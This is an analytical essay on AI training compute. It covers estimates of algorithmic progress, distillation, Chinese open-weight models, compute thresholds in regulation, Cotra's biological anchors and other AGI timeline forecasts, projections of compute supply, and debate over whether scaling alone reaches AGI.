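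In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimated how far training compute, release date and developer each explained the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. Ten times the compute raised a score of 50% to 69%. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. Some companies also had a large advantage of their own. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did.

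At the frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. I would not rely on that number much, because it comes from comparing Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is more than twice the compute of the 100-day run on this cluster, and 20 times the 2 × 10^26 FLOP that OpenAI's naming pattern suggests. With the lower figure, extra compute would account for about three-quarters of the improvement between the two models instead of more than all of it. Using Llama 2 as the starting point also overstates the growth in compute, because GPT-4 was already out and had used about 25 times as much. Compute was still the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues removed the models with the most speculative figures. But the study leaves out reasoning models, so it misses one of the largest recent changes in method.

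### Methods that pay only at scale

Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, the leading language model design before the Transformer, and removed individual improvements to see how much more compute a model needed without them. Together the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even when they included published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total saving was less than a factor of 100.

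Much of the missing gain appeared as the models got larger. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023:

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
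|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that save more compute at larger scale make up 88% of the total. If this is right, earlier studies credited new methods with gains that came partly from bigger training runs.

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how the miscounting works with a deliberately extreme formula:

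capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 10, so capability is 100. Ten times the compute raises capability to 10,000, a hundredfold gain, even though the methods haven't changed. Under the usual formula, capability = A × T, tenfold of that gain would count as the result of better methods. The appendix also gives a less gloomy explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because labs kept making their runs larger. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that work at small scale.

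The experiment's weak point is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline result. The answer also depends on the baseline. Ever-larger mixtures of experts become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but show no efficiency growth relative to an ordinary dense Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture design as a constant twofold saving.

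### Experiments use compute too

If a method helps only at large scale, a lab has to test it at that scale to find out. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas work in small models but give disappointing results in large ones. Conversely, Epoch AI suggests that training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, though the same idea became very valuable in larger models.

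Developing better methods therefore takes compute, but the estimates above count only the compute used to train each model. OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs, and much of the rest to work out what to put in them. If a lab lost nine-tenths of its chips, its next model would be worse because the final run would be smaller, and later models would also be worse because of the experiments the lab couldn't do. Anyone who compared only the final runs would mistake the effect of those missing experiments for a decline in the researchers' inventiveness. On the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster, the compute for the 100-day run would be enough for about 5,500 experiments the size of GPT-3's training.

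The rate of efficiency gains also affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this for a fixed stock of compute used to run AI researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency gains, but in none of those with the slowest fifth. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, so it may overestimate the chance of sustained acceleration.

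### Better data and distillation

Studies usually count better training data as a better method. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the gain attributed to methods. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, was trained on vast amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmarks, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Llama 2 may well have retained more from obscure sources such as old forum posts, but benchmarks don't measure that.

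In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models on combinations of public model recipes and datasets, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest dataset cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7, judged by ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using both cut it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year, compared with the 44 that multiplying the two would give.

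Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. Many design changes keep large runs from breaking down, so they save no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. Careful data filtering may also help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes the gain from better methods even harder to measure. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but somebody still has to train the stronger model first. Some of Microsoft's 61-fold advantage probably also comes from distillation, since the company trained its small Phi models on AI-generated text.

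Similar estimates of algorithmic progress can be misleading because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the required compute halves every six to eight months. Two are about the compute needed to train a model. The third is about the compute needed to run one, and the post attributes that decline mostly to distillation.

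The next table shows how each estimate would divide the credit if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Estimate | Basis | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments on small models | 1.57× | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss of 231 models | 3× | 59% |
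| Mertens and colleagues | Scores of 809 models, shared methods only | about 3.5× | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6× | 47% |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, all training stages | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI | Models that reached each level with least compute | about 60× | 28% |

Controlled experiments give the lowest estimates of how fast methods improve, and comparisons of released models give higher ones. Part of the gap is real progress that the experiments miss because they leave out reinforcement learning and most synthetic data. Distillation and training aimed at the tests probably also inflate the estimates from released models.

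### Chinese open-weight models as a test

Chinese labs provide a rough test of how far better methods can make up for a shortage of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The gap in ability is much smaller than that might suggest. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models from any country were four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) behind the best closed ones. The lag was longer for hacking and other cyber skills, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro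 was 93 days behind, compared with 177 for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model.

A shortage of compute alone would produce a gap of about eight ECI points. At the slope found in the Llama families, eight points corresponds to five to eight times the training compute. If so, the methods behind the best open models would be about as good as those of the American leaders. This comparison is rough because company spending covers much more than training, and MiniMax and Z.ai aren't the only companies that make leading open models.

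However, those methods include learning from American models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, which may also be a sign of distillation, although it could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web. Followers can also skip experiments once a leader has shown what works. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final training runs than OpenAI did, as you would expect if it needed fewer experiments, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

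SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance such as reasoning. Other labs then work out what it did, distil its models and close the gap until the next advance.

Nobody knows how far Chinese models would lag behind American ones without this help. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, it should slow down too. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese labs face export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But because these pressures are arriving together, we couldn't tell from a wider gap whether chips or distillation had mattered more.

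Since 2023, no Chinese model has taken the lead on the ECI. Better methods and distillation have let labs with less compute reach a given level within months of the leaders, but so far not before them. This fits the idea that compute helps determine which lab reaches a new level first, though American labs have other advantages, including earlier access to their own unpublished research.

### Compute thresholds in regulation

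Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Biden's executive order on AI set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for models and 10^20 FLOP/s for data centres, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 600-exaFLOP/s cluster's speed is six times the order's data-centre threshold. At the speed assumed for the 100-day run, the cluster would pass the EU's training threshold in 14 hours and the order's in just under six days.

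Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that FLOP thresholds and export controls on AI chips both assume that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities. While that held, regulation was easier because few companies could afford giant runs and scaling laws gave some warning of what the next model could do. Caputo wrote when pretraining seemed to be stalling and reasoning models were improving fast. If pretraining did hit a limit, many more companies could reach it, and they would then compete through methods that a FLOP threshold might miss. Caputo suggested giving regulators more capacity, requiring more openness from developers, and monitoring data, inference compute and new algorithms.

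OpenAI used its largest training run ever for GPT-6 Astra, so the predicted stall hasn't lasted. The persistent gap between Chinese and American models also suggests that access to chips still matters. A fixed threshold also weakens over time because better methods keep lowering the compute a dangerous model needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of a 3- to 60-fold reduction each year. After two years, matching a model that originally took 10^25 FLOP would take 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slowest rate and 2.8 × 10^21 at the fastest. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually the training would fit on clusters too small for them to monitor.

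The EU has some protection against this because the European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. Caputo still expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumes" implies. The Commission's AI Office can't examine every model, and a FLOP count is a simple way to decide where to look.

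## How much training compute AGI might take

Estimates of the training compute needed for AGI range from about 10^24 FLOP to more than 10^41. The 100-day run on the 600-exaFLOP/s cluster would use 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, which is about 1,700 times the lowest estimate but far below the highest.

### Comparing the cluster with a brain

The oldest method is to estimate when computers will match the human brain. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

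The most careful estimate of the brain's speed comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. The main method is to count signals between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between these cells, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

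One way to estimate an upper limit on the brain's computation is from the energy it uses. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that there is a better than even chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

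If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the cluster's peak speed equals that of 600,000 brains, and a single H100 equals about two. Across the range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, the cluster's equivalent goes from 60 million brains down to 6,000. At 10^21, the cluster would be slower than one brain.

The same figure gives a crude estimate of training compute. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds). At the speed Nvidia measured for DeepSeek-V3, the cluster would do that much in 80 minutes, and about 1,800 times as much in the 100-day run. GPT-4's training run had already used about 20 times the brain's 30-year total in 2022, and few people thought the result was AGI.

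One reason is that Carlsmith's figure is for running a mind, and training one takes far more compute. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero trained by playing nearly 5 million games of Go against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

People also learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million in thirty years. The dense model that the cluster could train would be trained on 75 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. But a child also has sight, touch and the chance to try things out, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, so counting only a lifetime of brain activity leaves out much of what went into making an adult. The brain may also have a better learning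 algorithm than anything in AI, in which case extra compute makes up for not knowing that algorithm.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for all this in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. In the report, Cotra gave six estimates of the compute needed to train such a system with the methods of 2020, which Epoch AI summarised in 2022.

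The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a person's brain does from birth to age 32. Cotra put it at about 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the result of the simple calculation above, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. A much lower estimate would also have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative, and it wasn't.

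At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons, which totals about 10^41 FLOP. This assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any one time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm.

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors based on neural networks. They assume that the AI does about as much computation per second of experience as a brain and has as many parameters as a typical network of that speed. Scaling laws then give the number of training examples it needs, and

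training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. A next-word prediction can be checked almost at once, but when a model is learning to run a company, it might take a year to tell whether a decision was good. Cotra used a short horizon of up to about 17 minutes, a medium one of up to 12 days and a long one of up to 32 years. The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but its model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

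The table shows each anchor's compute requirement as a multiple of the 100-day run's compute. Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, so the last two columns lower the multiples to account for six years of better methods, using two of the rates of improvement that researchers have estimated.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | FLOP with 2020 methods | Gap with 2020 methods | Gap if methods improved 3× a year | Gap if methods improved 10× a year |
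|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 6× | Passed | Passed |
| Short horizon | 15% | 10^32 | 59,000× | 81× | Passed |
| Genome | 10% | 10^33 | 590,000× | 810× | Passed |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 18 million× | 24,000× | 18× |
| Long horizon | 20% | 10^37 | 5.9 billion× | 8.1 million× | 5,900× |
| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 59 trillion× | 81 billion× | 59 million× |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The last two columns may overstate the run's progress toward AGI, because researchers measured the gains from better methods on text prediction and benchmarks. Methods might not have improved as fast for the abilities AI still needs to reach AGI.

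To turn compute into dates, Cotra assumed that methods would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on a single run would eventually reach 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave a chance of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050, and Cotra chose 2050 as the median. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised those chances to 15% and 60% and moved the median to about 2040. Cotra made the change because progress had been surprisingly fast, short-horizon training looked more promising, and she had lowered the threshold for what would count as transformative.

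### How the anchors have held up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thought the whole method was wrong. He saw no reason why AGI should need as much compute as some biological process, and he expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. In the same way, nobody could have forecast the aeroplane from trends in earlier machines. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because researchers who found that deep learning would take until the 2050s would look for a faster method.

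Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. He argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors give a rough range. This works better for the upper end, because if brute force would succeed at some level of compute, cleverer methods can only bring the date forward. The anchors give little indication of how early it could be.

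The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper, since with enough compute even re-running evolution becomes possible. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the report's forecast of better methods rested on a single paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to be the weak point. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's growth rates with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but expected methods to improve about 1.3-fold a year, when they improved about threefold. Combined with smaller errors in the same direction, this led Cotra to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the gap compounds to almost 700-fold.

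Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. When the forecaster John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already warned that Cotra's report was overconfident because it used single values for these rates instead of a range.

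According to Astral Codex Ten, most of Cotra's premises have held up, and the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky described has not happened. This is fair for the inputs, which anyone can now check. But nobody can check her anchors, the estimates of how much compute AGI takes, until there is an agreed example of AGI.

The retrospective also rules out the shortest horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, which needn't match the length of the tasks a model can do. Developers pretrain models to predict the next token, which is about as short a horizon as possible, and the best models can now do tasks that take a person a working week. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks helped, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that training on short examples achieves more than Cotra feared in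 2020. Also, if methods have improved threefold a year, nobody has yet come near the short-horizon anchor's 10^32 FLOP.

### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) started from scaling laws instead of biology. They argued that a model must be about as competent as human scientists if it writes scientific papers that an expert can't tell from theirs. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, and the loss determines how much of the model's text a reader needs to see to tell it from human writing.

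A judge who reads a text one token at a time can estimate whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token is slightly more probable under one hypothesis than the other, so it shifts the judge's odds. For an ideal judge reading human text, the average shift per token, in natural logarithms, is exactly L − E, the removable part of the model's loss. A model at the irreducible loss E would predict human text as well as possible, and the judge couldn't distinguish its writing from a person's.

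A judge who starts at 50:50 and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.2. One verdict in ten will be wrong, so the average evidence in the right direction when the judge stops is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76. The average number of tokens the judge needs is therefore

k ≈ S × 1.76 / (L − E)

S is the slowdown, which accounts for people noticing only some of the evidence. An ideal judge has a slowdown of 1. Nobody has measured it for human experts, so Epoch AI polled its own staff. Their answers had a median of 53 and mostly fell between 10 and 290.

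With the two sets of Chinchilla constants, the removable loss of the 100-day run is 0.075 or 0.038. A judge would then need this many tokens to identify its writing:

| Judge's slowdown | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 23 | 46 |
| 10 | 230 | 460 |
| 53 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 290 | 6,800 | 13,500 |

Epoch AI estimates that a typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. With the middle slowdown, a model would need a removable loss of about 0.017 to keep up the imitation for that long. That takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP with the published constants and 1.7 × 10^29 with the corrected ones. The two fits therefore differ more than a hundredfold, although they use largely the same experiments. Both figures are for 2022 methods. If methods have since improved threefold a year, the 100-day run would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2022 methods,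 which is very close to the lower figure but about 150 times less than the higher one.

Even if the constants were right, these targets would be too high for many purposes, because a model can be competent without being a good mimic. For example, a Go program that beats every human player is easy to tell from a human. To fool an ideal judge, a model has to reproduce people's typing errors and verbal habits as well as their reasoning. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) therefore describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, and criticizes the paper for not making this clearer. Reinforcement learning has since widened the gap between mimicry and competence, because it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them.

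The bound could also be too low. The Chinchilla constants come from general web text, and Epoch AI acknowledges that scientific writing may follow a different curve. A paper may read convincingly but report an experiment that never took place. The formula also assumes that evidence accumulates evenly through a text, but a long text can go wrong in one place, as when a proof contradicts its first page.

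Epoch AI built a forecast on this method. It required a model to fool its judge for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, then lowered the compute requirement to allow for the looseness of the bound. The adjustment multiplied the number of orders of magnitude above 10^25 FLOP by five-sevenths, so 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. The forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. It can't be called wrong yet, but the five-sevenths factor, the slowdown and the required length were all judgements.

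### Extrapolating from the models themselves

Once language models were good enough to measure, forecasters began extrapolating from their performance. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He estimated that larger training runs and better methods each added about half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, and he added the gains from turning chatbots into agents. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years, and he argued that another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce AGI.

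Aschenbrenner's forecast of compute growth has held up well. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for 100 days, it used about 70 times GPT-4's compute. The two models were released three and a half years apart, so that would be growth of 0.53 orders of magnitude a year. But he used an analogy to judge when that growth would lead to AGI. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary school pupil, and expected the next jump to lead to an expert. A model that finds new mathematics but can't yet meet an ordinary office's standards doesn't fit on that scale.

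The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, models a more specific target, the Automated Coder, which is an AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Its model estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, then simulates how fast such a system would improve AI research. The first version, from December 2025, extrapolated METR's time horizons until they seemed long enough for an Automated Coder. It allowed for slower growth in chips and researchers, and for AI already helping with the work. In most of the simulations, better software contributes more to progress towards AGI than extra training compute does.

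Nobody knows what time horizon would make an AI an Automated Coder, so a 2026 update from the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the target. They extrapolate AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

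All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. This agreement is only modest support for the dates, because the same few people chose the inputs to each method and admit they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. The starting point is also uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that their own uplift was 4x, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low.

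These forecasts have changed a lot. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, mainly because it assumed less help from AI in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder has since moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group also estimates that events are moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI's future, published a forecast of the year's time horizons in January that already looked too conservative by early March.

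The AI Futures Project's website now shows scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute. The project explains that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

Whitfill and colleagues asked what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If the compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

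growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where the growth rates are logarithmic, γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and λ/β is how strongly methods respond to experiments. The constants don't change, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, for example, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would take about two years and nine months to double.

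In a projection based on OpenAI's own spending plans, compute growth slows from about 2028, and AI completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer because AI would reach the higher rate later even without the slowdown, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

So far, the horizon is ahead of even the faster path. The best models reached about a working week in November 2026, and two more doublings at the old seven-month pace would take them to a working month in early 2028. This doesn't refute the model, because the slowdown it describes hasn't started. The model's biggest assumption is that compute, rather than labour, limits research. If AI researchers could find better methods without many more chips, the delays would be shorter.

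### How much compute there will be

Training compute for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In 2024, Epoch AI found that growth of fourfold a year could probably continue to 2030. That would allow a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, some 120 times the size of the 100-day run. Starting from the size of the 100-day run at the end of 2026, training compute would reach that level in three years at fivefold growth, or about three and a half at fourfold.

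| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Networks like today's | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency matters because each update to a model has to wait for data to pass through every layer and back. Processing more text in each update helps, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text adds little.

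Epoch AI expects power to be the first constraint on the size of training runs. It estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, even after allowing for more efficient chips, 8-bit arithmetic and a longer run. Colossus 2, the largest site in late 2026, has about 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment. On today's chips, the run would need about 39 clusters of 600 exaFLOP/s for 300 days, or eight sites the size of Colossus 2. Those clusters would cost about $260 billion at GB200 prices. If the price of compute keeps falling at its recent rate, they would cost around $100 billion by the end of 2029.

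Epoch AI examined what is technically feasible, but money may run out before electricity does. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the cost of a frontier training system has been growing 2.35-fold a year. The Abilene site comes to $22–28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay describes the first figure as borderline plausible and the second as implausible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. The essay projects that training systems will become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

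A reader of the essay objected that chipmakers would have to cut their profit margins if demand stalled, and that factories would keep making more chips, so growth might settle nearer 1.56-fold a year. The author replied that chipmakers could give up their margins only once, which would save less than three of the 22 years. On either figure, growth would be far slower than it is now. Another reader pointed out that the slowdown would take time to show, because labs need a year or more to make full use of new chips, and guessed that progress would be noticeably slower by 2031 or 2032.

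Epoch AI has since argued that compute growth is likely to slow soon. Investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see returns from one cluster before they pay for the next, and bigger clusters take longer to build. Chip supply is also likely to slow growth. The world's total 8-bit AI computing power grew only about 2.6-fold in the latest year with estimates. If the largest training run keeps growing fivefold a year while the total grows 2.6-fold, its share of the world's chips will almost double each year, which can't last long.

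The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends heavily on whether methods also improve more slowly. The table below gives the year in which the largest training run would reach each of four of Cotra's anchors. It starts from the 100-day run at the end of 2026 and assumes a threefold yearly gain from methods since 2020. In the slowdown columns, compute growth drops from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year at the end of 2028.

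| Anchor | No slowdown | Compute slows, methods don't | Methods slow in step with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2030 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Long horizon | 2032 | 2036 | 2047 |

The right-hand column uses Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that finding better methods takes ever more compute for experiments. Under that assumption, slower chip growth delays the medium-horizon anchor by about seven years, compared with less than two if methods keep improving at the old pace. The slower growth does not delay the short-horizon anchor, because a training run would reach it before the money was expected to run out.

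## Is more compute alone enough for AGI?

Almost nobody who trains these models thinks the training recipe of 2020 would reach AGI with more compute alone. People disagree about today's recipe, which is pretraining on text followed by RL. Some think it needs only more compute, data and tasks to reach AGI, while others think it lacks some ability that none of these will supply.

### The case that nothing is missing

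Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case for scaling. He wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, and in February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter very little compared with seven things: raw compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two that keep the arithmetic numerically stable.

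Only two of the seven ingredients, raw compute and length of training, are about training compute. Amodei is therefore claiming that the list is short and that the field already has everything on it, which is a weaker claim than saying compute alone is enough.

Amodei's main new evidence is that RL seems to scale as pretraining did, with scores on a wide variety of tasks rising steadily each time training grows by the same factor. He also points to GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of fiction and which generalised poorly, and GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of web pages and did much better. He expects RL to generalise better in the same way as labs move from maths contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. Published experiments give this only mixed support, since RL on maths made some small open models worse at other tasks, but their training was much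 narrower than the kind he describes.

Amodei gave 90% odds that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center", and roughly even odds that it would take one to three years. His technical doubts were mostly about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also said that AGI had not arrived.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put it more bluntly in April 2026, telling Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". In line with this view, OpenAI had just stopped offering video generation to concentrate its limited compute on the GPT models. But the evidence he gave publicly was mostly a roadmap that outsiders can't see and a physics problem that a model had solved in 12 hours. He also agreed that OpenAI might miss something by betting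 on one kind of model, and said its video research would continue as part of its work on robotics.

By his own account, OpenAI's models had the best results in programming contests but fell behind on real software because they had never seen a messy codebase. OpenAI caught up by building training environments with similar mess, including odd interruptions. A bigger cluster wouldn't have fixed this without the new environments.

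### From a record of gains to AGI

People who forecast a plateau have a poor record. In December 2025, *Grok-5* (Buntz, 2025) predicted that xAI's next big model would run into "the same reasoning ceiling as everyone else", although Elon Musk had said it had a shot at being true AGI. Whatever happens with Grok 5, models have since passed that ceiling. Epoch AI gives a capability score of 154 to Gemini 3 Pro, released three weeks before that article, and 174 to the best model a year later.

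An unbroken record of gains doesn't have to lead to AGI, though. The post *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could max out the benchmarks without being AGI, the recent pace is temporary, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work gives some support to the first, since even the models with the highest scores fell short of the standard for an employee. As for the second, a lack of money alone could end the recent pace, which is why, according to the post, some people inside the labs used to expect AGI either while companies were still rapidly buying more chips or much later.

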